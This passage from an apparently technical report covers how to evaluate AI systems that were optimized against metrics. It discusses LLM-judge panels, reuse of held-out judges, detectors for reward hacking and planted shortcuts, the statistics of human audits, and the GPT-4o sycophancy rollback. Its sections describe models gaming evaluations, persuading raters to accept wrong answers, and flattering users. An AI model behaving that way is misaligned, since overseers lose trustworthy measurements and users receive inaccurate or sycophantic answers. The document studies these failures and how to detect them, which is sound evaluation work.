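Averaging the scores of judges from different families reduces the random differences between them, but it leaves the inflation they share with the target unchanged. In the selection model, suppose each of three judges has errors as large as the target's and correlated with them at 0.7. With q² = s² = 1 and k = 2, quality rises by 1.41, while each judge's score rises by 2.40 on average, and so does the mean of the three scores.

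A panel of LLM judges reduces bias if its members have opposite biases, for example if one judge overrates long answers and another underrates them. Judges with similar biases don't correct each other, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with ensembles of reward models.

Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison with experts shows how little a panel may add. They used macro-F1, which averages a judge's accuracy on passes and on failures (100 is perfect agreement):

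| Evaluator | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel was no better than its individual members or the stronger training judge it was supposed to check. On another set of answers, each member agreed with the majority of the other two at least 95% of the time, so a majority vote would seldom have changed any one member's verdict. Some of the remaining disagreement with experts probably comes from the experts' own inconsistency, which no panel could remove.

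Agreement between two judges was also weak evidence in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents take planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 93.6% of runs. Human annotators then labelled a small set of cases, most of them deliberately chosen to be difficult. Each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases (76%). When the judges agreed with each other, they matched it in 18 of 23 (78%), so a second judge's agreement added almost no evidence that a label was correct on these cases. Both rates understate the judges' accuracy on ordinary runs, which are easier to label.

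Panels are more useful for choosing which answers people should read. An answer is worth checking when the judges disagree, but people also have to sample the answers on which the judges agree, as with two metrics.

### How reuse wears out a held-out judge

A held-out judge stops being held out when developers use its scores to make decisions. Suppose they save 30 versions of a system during training and release the one that the judge scores highest. This is best-of-N selection among whole systems. If all 30 were equally good and the judge's average scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner would appear about 2 points better than it is. Versions saved close together make similar mistakes, so the actual inflation would be smaller.

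The 31.2% peak in Yang and colleagues' medical run is a maximum of this kind, because they scored the system every 20 steps for 600 steps and reported the best result. When they compare training methods, they avoid the problem by averaging each run's scores over steps 400 to 600.

Using a judge to choose among 30 versions of a system optimizes against it far less than using it as the reward at every training step. The optimization increases when developers also use the judge to choose learning rates, revise rubrics and decide which experiments to continue, because each decision favors whatever the judge scores highly, including what it overrates.

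A similar problem arises in statistics when analysts test many ideas on the same held-out data. In 2015 Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout" to address it. The analysts never see the held-out data directly. For each question, a program compares the answers from the training data and the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added. The held-out data then remains valid for many more questions, as long as large differences are rare.

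Developers can apply this directly to the prompts they use for testing, since a system can be overfitted to a particular set of prompts. The method gives no such guarantee for the judge's biases, which are the same on every prompt. Fresh prompts can remove the luck from a score, but only a different evaluator can reveal a bias. A practical rule is therefore to use two judges:

1. Use a working judge freely for choosing versions and settings.
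2. Choose a reporting judge in advance, as distant as possible from both the target evaluator and the working judge, and don't look at its scores during development.
3. Run the reporting judge once on the final system and the baseline, with new prompts, and publish the result whatever it is.
4. If the result leads to a change in the system, treat the reporting judge as a working judge from then on and find another for the next report.

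Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to choose when to stop training without using a judge. They show the trained system the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the system learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four of their main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But the gap measures only how well the system has absorbed the rubric. With the stronger training judge, it kept narrowing even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained system.

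### Testing a judge on known-bad answers

Zheng and colleagues showed in 2024 that giving the same uninformative answer to every prompt could score highly on benchmarks that use LLM judges. Developers should therefore test a judge on answers they know to be bad before relying on it. For a system trained with reinforcement learning, a good source of bad answers is a copy trained for too long, because its failures are likely to resemble those of the real system. Developers can also alter good answers in ways that should never raise the score, such as adding a sentence of self-praise or repeating a paragraph, and check that the score doesn't rise.

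Judges vary widely in how accurately they detect exploits. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 collections of model outputs labelled as honest work or as exploiting an evaluation. On about 5,000 of these outputs, Qwen 3.5 Flash was right 93% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the honest ones. GPT-5 Nano was right 75% of the time and wrongly flagged 35% of the honest ones. The four strongest judges with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long records of agents using tools than on other material.

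These judges were asked directly whether the output exploited the evaluation. A model that can recognise a trick when asked may still reward it when asked only for a quality score, so developers should run the test with the same prompt they will use for scoring. Models differ just as much when they grade against rubrics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, cites a comparison of 18 judges on difficult, disputed criteria. Their accuracy ranged from 56%, not much better than guessing, to 85%.

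### Which comparisons need people

Judges are most reliable on narrow questions whose answer is visible in the text. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), four judges answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a prompt openly described a trick for gaming the score. They matched individual human labels in 211 of 240 cases, or 88%. A judge this accurate can estimate how often a known fault occurs before and after training, and people can check a sample of its verdicts to correct the count. It can also reject a system that clearly fails the task, such as one that answers in the wrong language.

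Overall quality is harder to judge, especially if training has changed the system's style. People have to compare the outputs when the claimed gain is small, when the judge may be related to the system's training data, or when the system may be more accurate than the judge on the subject. They are also needed when two reasonable prompts produce opposite verdicts from the same judges, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run. Adding more LLM judges can't determine whether the more complete answer or the shorter, more accurate one serves a patient better, so physicians would have to read both.

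## Designing a human audit

A human audit measures how much better people rate a system's outputs after optimization than before. Developers can usually afford ratings for only a sample of the outputs, and a badly chosen sample or a careless rating procedure can be as misleading as a metric.

### The baseline and the raters

The baseline should be the unoptimized version of the same system, given the same inputs and instructions. WMT's ratings of Shy-hunyuan-MT did not include this comparison. If the developer uses a metric to choose among samples, raters should see a random sample as well as the greedy output, since a chosen sample that rates below the greedy output doesn't by itself show that the metric favours bad outputs.

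The same person should score both versions of an item, so that most of the difference in strictness between raters cancels. If one panel rated the baseline and another the optimized system, a difference in strictness like the one between Kocmi and colleagues' two MQM panels would look like a very large gain or loss. Kovacs and colleagues had a single rater score 11 or 15 versions of each segment, depending on the language pair.

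Using the same items for both systems also makes the result more precise, because a hard sentence lowers both scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) measured this on six sets of WMT ratings. For English to German in 2022, rating the two systems on different segments increased the variance of the estimated difference by 128%, so an unpaired audit would have needed about 2.3 times as many segments. For English to Chinese in 2023, the increase was only 16%, but pairing helped on average in all six sets.

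Raters shouldn't know which version is which, and the order should be random. They can still recognize the optimized system by its style, for example if training has taught it to use headings. Several people should share the work, so that one person's tastes don't decide the result. Having two people rate the same small random sample of items shows how much the result depends on who did the rating.

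### Choosing the segments

The developer should draw the main sample at random before looking at any metric scores. Otherwise it is easy to pick segments that look interesting, which are often the ones where the metric moved most. Some outputs may be identical in both versions. Nobody needs to rate those, but they must count as zero gains in the average, or the audit will overstate the effect of the optimization.

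A random sample contains few of the segments where the metric reports its largest gains, which are the likeliest places to find outputs that exploit it. Tan and colleagues' Chinese sentence in place of an Icelandic one was an extreme example. The developer can add segments from this group, as long as the rule for choosing them is fixed in advance and the analysis gives each group its proper weight. Here is an invented example with 500 rated segments, in MQM points, counting a lower penalty as a gain:

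| Segments | Share of test set | Rated | Metric's gain | Human gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest metric gains | 10% | 200 | 3.0 | −0.8 |
| All others | 90% | 300 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The first group makes up 40% of the 500 human ratings but only 10% of the test set, so a plain average of the human gains gives it too much weight and comes out at −0.2, a loss. Weighting each group by its share of the test set gives 0.1 × (−0.8) + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.10, a small gain. The metric's gain, weighted the same way, is 0.66, so 0.56 points of it are inflated. About two thirds of that inflation comes from the first group.

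The extra segments make the overall average less precise. If human gains vary equally in both groups, these 500 ratings give the same precision as a random sample of about 364. That loss is reasonable if the developer wants to examine the worst cases closely, but not if the developer only wants to know the overall gain.

### How many segments to rate

For each segment, subtract the optimized version's penalty from the baseline's. If these differences have standard deviation sd, the average over n segments has a standard error of sd/√n. At the usual 5% level, a result is significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true gain δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Solving for n gives

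n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · sd² / δ²

With sd = 4 MQM points and δ = 0.5, the audit needs 502 segments. These inputs are illustrative, and a developer should estimate sd from a small pilot. The table shows how much the answer depends on both:

| Standard deviation | To detect 0.25 | To detect 0.5 | To detect 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 502 | 126 | 32 |
| 4 | 2,008 | 502 | 126 |
| 6 | 4,516 | 1,129 | 283 |

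Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many segments. With a standard deviation of 4, the 400 segments that Kovacs and colleagues used in each translation direction are enough to detect a difference of about 0.56, and all 2,400 together are enough to detect about 0.23. This fits their results for the ensemble of metrics, whose overall gain of 0.25 was highly significant while its gain of 0.33 in English to German alone was not.

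The formula assumes the segments are independent, but segments from one document share a topic and often repeat the same mistake, such as a mistranslated name. If each document contributes 10 segments whose differences correlate at 0.1, the required number of segments rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, from 502 to 954. Taking fewer segments from more documents avoids most of this increase, though raters then have to read more context for each judgment.

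Failing to find a significant loss isn't evidence that there is none. If 400 segments show an average gain of zero, the 95% interval still runs from −0.39 to 0.39. A developer who wants to rule out harm should decide beforehand how large a loss is tolerable, then check that the interval excludes any larger loss.

The same formula applies to the inflated gain. Here sd is the standard deviation, across segments, of the metric's gain minus the human gain, with both on the same scale.

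### An audit of 30 prompts

Published audits are often much smaller. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on pairs of images chosen by how accurately they displayed requested text. One existing training method raised the text score from 0.59 to 0.70 but lowered the scores on all three held-out evaluators. Their method raised all four scores. They then ran a human evaluation because, as they acknowledge, reward models can't fully determine whether images are better.

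The evaluation used the first 30 prompts of the test set, and one of the paper's authors was the only rater. It was good design to have the rater judge text accuracy and visual quality separately, so that more readable text couldn't hide a worse picture, and to allow ties.

Thirty comparisons can reveal only a very large difference. Without ties, one method has to win 21 of the 30 for a significant result, and it has an 80% chance of doing so only if people would prefer it about 75% of the time. The bigger problem is that the only rater is an author, who knows what the new method's images tend to look like and has a reason to want it to win. There is no second rating to reveal any bias. The result can suggest that nothing went obviously wrong, but it can't show how much of the gain in automatic scores was real.

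### Combining ratings with metric scores

An audit leaves most of the test set unrated, but the metric can score all of it. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which statisticians introduced in 2023, combines the two sources. For the difference between two systems, its simplest form is

estimated human gain = metric's gain on all items + average of (human gain − metric's gain) on the audited items

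Suppose the metric shows a gain of 1.0 over 10,000 segments. On the 500 audited segments, the metric's gain is 1.1 and the human gain is 0.5. The correction is 0.5 − 1.1 = −0.6, so the estimated human gain is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. PPI gives a lower estimate than the human ratings alone because the metric improved slightly more on the audited segments than on the rest, which suggests the sample was a little too favourable.

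The inflated gain is the metric's gain minus the human gain, and the correction estimates the negative of this difference. A developer who uses PPI therefore also gets an estimate of the inflation, here 0.6, with no extra work.

The correction has to come from human ratings of the optimized system's own outputs, and developers need new ratings after each major round of optimization because the inflation can grow. Suppose a developer measures a correction of −0.2 on an early version and reuses it after further training, when the inflation has grown to 0.6. With a metric gain of 1.0, the developer would report a human gain of 0.8 when the true figure is 0.4.

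#### How much weight to give the metric

The simple form can be less precise than ignoring the metric. Suppose that human gains and metric gains both have a standard deviation of 4 across segments and correlate at 0.3. The difference between them then has a variance of 16 + 16 − 2 × 0.3 × 16 = 22.4, compared with 16 for the human gains alone. Gao, Sicilia and Shi therefore use a weight λ:

estimated human gain = λ × (metric's gain on unaudited items) + average of (human gain − λ × metric's gain) on audited items

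Setting λ to 0 ignores the metric. If the unaudited set is much larger than the audited one, the best λ is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the human standard deviation to the metric's. Here that is 0.3, which reduces the variance from 16 to 14.6. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the metric is biased, and the two scores don't need a common scale. But the correction equals minus the inflation only when λ is 1, so for any other λ the developer has to calculate the inflation separately.

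Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested PPI by drawing repeated samples from large sets of WMT ratings, so they knew the true difference. When they used only the scores of GEMBA, an LLM judge, the 95% confidence intervals contained that difference about 30% of the time. With PPI, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

Very small audits need a different significance test. In simulations with 20 rated segments and no real difference, the standard PPI test reported a difference in up to 12.3% of cases instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test stayed near 5%. It repeatedly recalculates the result after randomly reversing the sign of each segment's differences, and counts how often the recalculated result is at least as large as the original.

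### Which metrics save the most ratings

With a large unaudited set, the share of human ratings that PPI saves is approximately the squared correlation between the metric's gains and the human gains on individual segments. A correlation of 0.4 saves about 16%. Gao, Sicilia and Shi averaged this share over all pairs of systems in each competition:

| Data | Best metric | Saved by best metric | Saved by chrF | Saved by BLEU |
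|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| English to Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 3.7% | 0.3% |

At best, a metric would reduce the illustrative audit from 502 segments to a little over 400, which is useful but modest. BLEU is practically useless for this purpose.

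The savings are small because predicting which of two translations is better, and by how much, is harder than predicting how good one translation is. In the 2024 Czech-to-Ukrainian data, the metrics' average correlation with human scores was 0.43 for individual translations but only 0.25 for the differences between two systems' translations. The best metric for ranking systems also isn't necessarily the best one for saving ratings. For English to German, the 2020 version of COMET matched the human ranking most closely by the competition's measure but came tenth in ratings saved.

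These figures come from ordinary comparisons between competition entries. After optimization, more of the metric's gain on each segment may be error, which would lower the correlation and the saving. The estimate would still be unbiased, because the developer measures the correction on the optimized outputs, but the audit might need nearly as many ratings as it would without the metric.

### Spending more ratings on the leading versions

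When a developer has to audit several versions, such as five checkpoints from one training run, giving each the same number of ratings uses much of the budget on versions that nobody would release. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the results so far to decide what to rate next, so that more ratings go to the most promising versions.

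Raters first score every version on the same few items. Each later rating goes to the version currently ranked r with probability proportional to 1/r. If the order of five versions stays the same, 1,000 ratings divide into about 438, 219, 146, 109 and 88. Zouhar and colleagues prove that this division is optimal if mistakes at rank r are weighted in proportion to 1/r², so that those near the top matter most, and if scores vary equally for every version.

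A refinement takes into account how close the versions are. If versions a and b have average scores μₐ and μ_b, standard deviations σₐ and σ_b, and nₐ and n_b ratings, the chance that their current order is right is roughly

Φ( |μₐ − μ_b| / √(σₐ²/nₐ + σ_b²/n_b) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With standard deviations of 4 and 100 ratings each, a gap of 1 point gives 96%, while a gap of 0.2 gives only 64%. The next ratings should go where they raise this certainty most, with extra weight for the top of the ranking. In simulations with WMT data, adaptive allocation ranked the leading systems more accurately than equal allocation did.

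Versions may have ratings on different items, and some items are harder than others. Zouhar and colleagues correct for this by modelling each score as the sum of the version's quality, the item's difficulty and noise. They fill in the missing scores before comparing averages.

The method needs two changes for an audit. First, raters should score the unoptimized baseline whenever they score another version, because every gain is measured against the baseline, yet it will often rank last and get the fewest ratings. Second, part of the final winner's lead will come from lucky ratings, for the reason Smith and Winkler described, so the developer should compare the winner with the baseline once more on fresh segments and report that result.

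### When raters approve of wrong answers

So far the raters' judgments have served as the measure of quality. But RLHF trains a system to produce answers that people approve of, so people may overrate the same answers that the reward model overrates.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct, then compared their verdicts with the known right answers. The tasks were questions about long stories, from the QuALITY dataset, and programming problems, from APPS. RLHF made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the story questions and 18.3 on the programming problems.

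An audit based on rater approval can report a gain when accuracy hasn't changed, if raters accept more of the wrong answers after training. Suppose that half of a system's answers are right both before and after training, and that raters accept 90% of the right ones each time. If they accept 40% of the wrong answers before training and 64% after it, their overall approval rises by 12 points, from 65% to 77%.

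A developer who knows how often raters accept right and wrong answers can correct for this:

accuracy = (approval − acceptance of wrong answers) / (acceptance of right answers − acceptance of wrong answers)

For the trained system, this gives (0.77 − 0.64) / (0.90 − 0.64) = 0.5, which is correct. Using the old acceptance rate of 40% gives 0.74 instead. As with PPI, the correction works only if the developer measures the raters' errors on the optimized system's outputs.

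#### The dispute over the training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the story experiment was not a realistic test of RLHF. The training code cut off each story after a few hundred tokens, and GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the possible answers and the system's argument, but none of the story. Under these conditions, the system could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it could raise its reward only by making its answers sound correct. When they reran the training, each resulting model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

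They then let both models read the full stories, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and let the system reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance. Yet the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, so missing text can't fully explain it.

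Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that the limits were deliberate, because real raters also lack the time to check everything. Chandna and colleagues reply that the original paper doesn't mention them. Their evidence covers one of the two reward models used for the story task, and they did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, a milder version of the same fault.

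The criticism greatly weakens the claim that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it matters less for the design of audits. The people in the study accepted more persuasive wrong answers after training, whatever caused the models to write them, and nobody has shown that finding to be mistaken. The dispute also suggests that raters should have the full source, including anything that training left out, because raters who see only the reward model's input will tend to miss the same errors.

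### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because the updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. In its statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

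In a longer account in May, OpenAI explained why its checks had not stopped the release. Its offline evaluations, which test a model before users see it, generally looked good, and the small share of users who got the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It later concluded that these testers had noticed something the other evaluations had missed.

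User approval was part of the training signal, and the A/B tests measured user approval again. If people tend to like answers that praise their plans, that tendency raises both the training signal and the test results. This resembles metric interference, such as when a flaw common to COMET and CometKiwi raises both scores. Testing more users would have made the result more precise without removing the bias.

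OpenAI's expert testers were a partly independent check, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk before. Some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. A vague sense that something is wrong is hard to weigh against favourable numbers. If the testers had counted how often the model endorsed a false claim before and after the update, OpenAI would have had a figure to weigh against those numbers.

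The evidence is a company's own explanation of one incident, so it can't show how often user approval misleads. But it shows that asking real people only whether they like an answer is not enough.

### What to ask besides which answer is better

Preference is a good measure of some qualities, such as tone or readability, because the reader's reaction is what matters. For accuracy, raters need enough information to find a mistake and a question that makes them look for it. The table lists some failures that a quick preference rating can miss and a way to test for each:

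| Failure | What the rater needs | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| A fluent translation adds a fact | The source text and its context | Does the translation state anything that the source doesn't? |
| A persuasive answer about a long document is wrong | The whole document and time to search it | Which passage supports the answer? |
| A program works only on simple cases | Tests that the system never saw | Which inputs make it fail? |
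| A chatbot agrees with a user's mistake | A prompt with a deliberate false claim | Did the answer correct the claim? |

The time limit for raters should depend on the task. Three minutes may be plenty to check one translated sentence but far too little to check a program. A developer can test whether a limit matters by letting some raters work without one. If the optimized system loses more approval than the baseline when raters take longer, part of its apparent gain came from raters being rushed.

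Raters' expertise also matters, as professional translators' re-rating of WMT's 2020 entries showed. Medical answers would similarly need physicians who can recognise a dangerous recommendation in a reassuring reply. Experts are also vulnerable to persuasion outside their own subject, so a general panel of highly educated raters is a poor substitute.

Where right answers exist, the audit should compare the raters' verdicts with them on at least part of the sample. The developer can then see whether raters have become more likely to approve wrong answers, which agreement among raters can't show. The right answers and hidden tests have to stay out of training, or the system may learn to satisfy them without improving elsewhere.

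Careful checking is expensive, but the arithmetic of PPI works for human ratings as well. Quick ratings take the place of the metric and careful ones the place of the human judgment:

estimated gain = quick raters' gain on all rated items + average of (careful gain − quick gain) on the carefully checked items

Suppose quick raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers and record a 12-point rise in approval. Specialists then check a random 200 of those pairs, taking as long as they need. On these 200, quick approval rose by 13 points but the share of correct answers rose by only 2. The correction is −11 points, which lowers the estimated gain from 12 points to 1. If the difference between careful and quick gains has a standard deviation of 50 points, the correction has a margin of error of about 7 points. This is precise enough to reject the 12-point gain, but not to tell whether the answers became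 slightly better or worse.

For some tasks, such as long research reports or advice about the distant future, nobody has the right answer and even specialists can't check everything. An audit can still cover the parts that people can verify, such as whether the cited sources exist and support the claims they are cited for. A system may improve on those parts while the rest gets worse, so a good audit result doesn't show that the whole answer is better.
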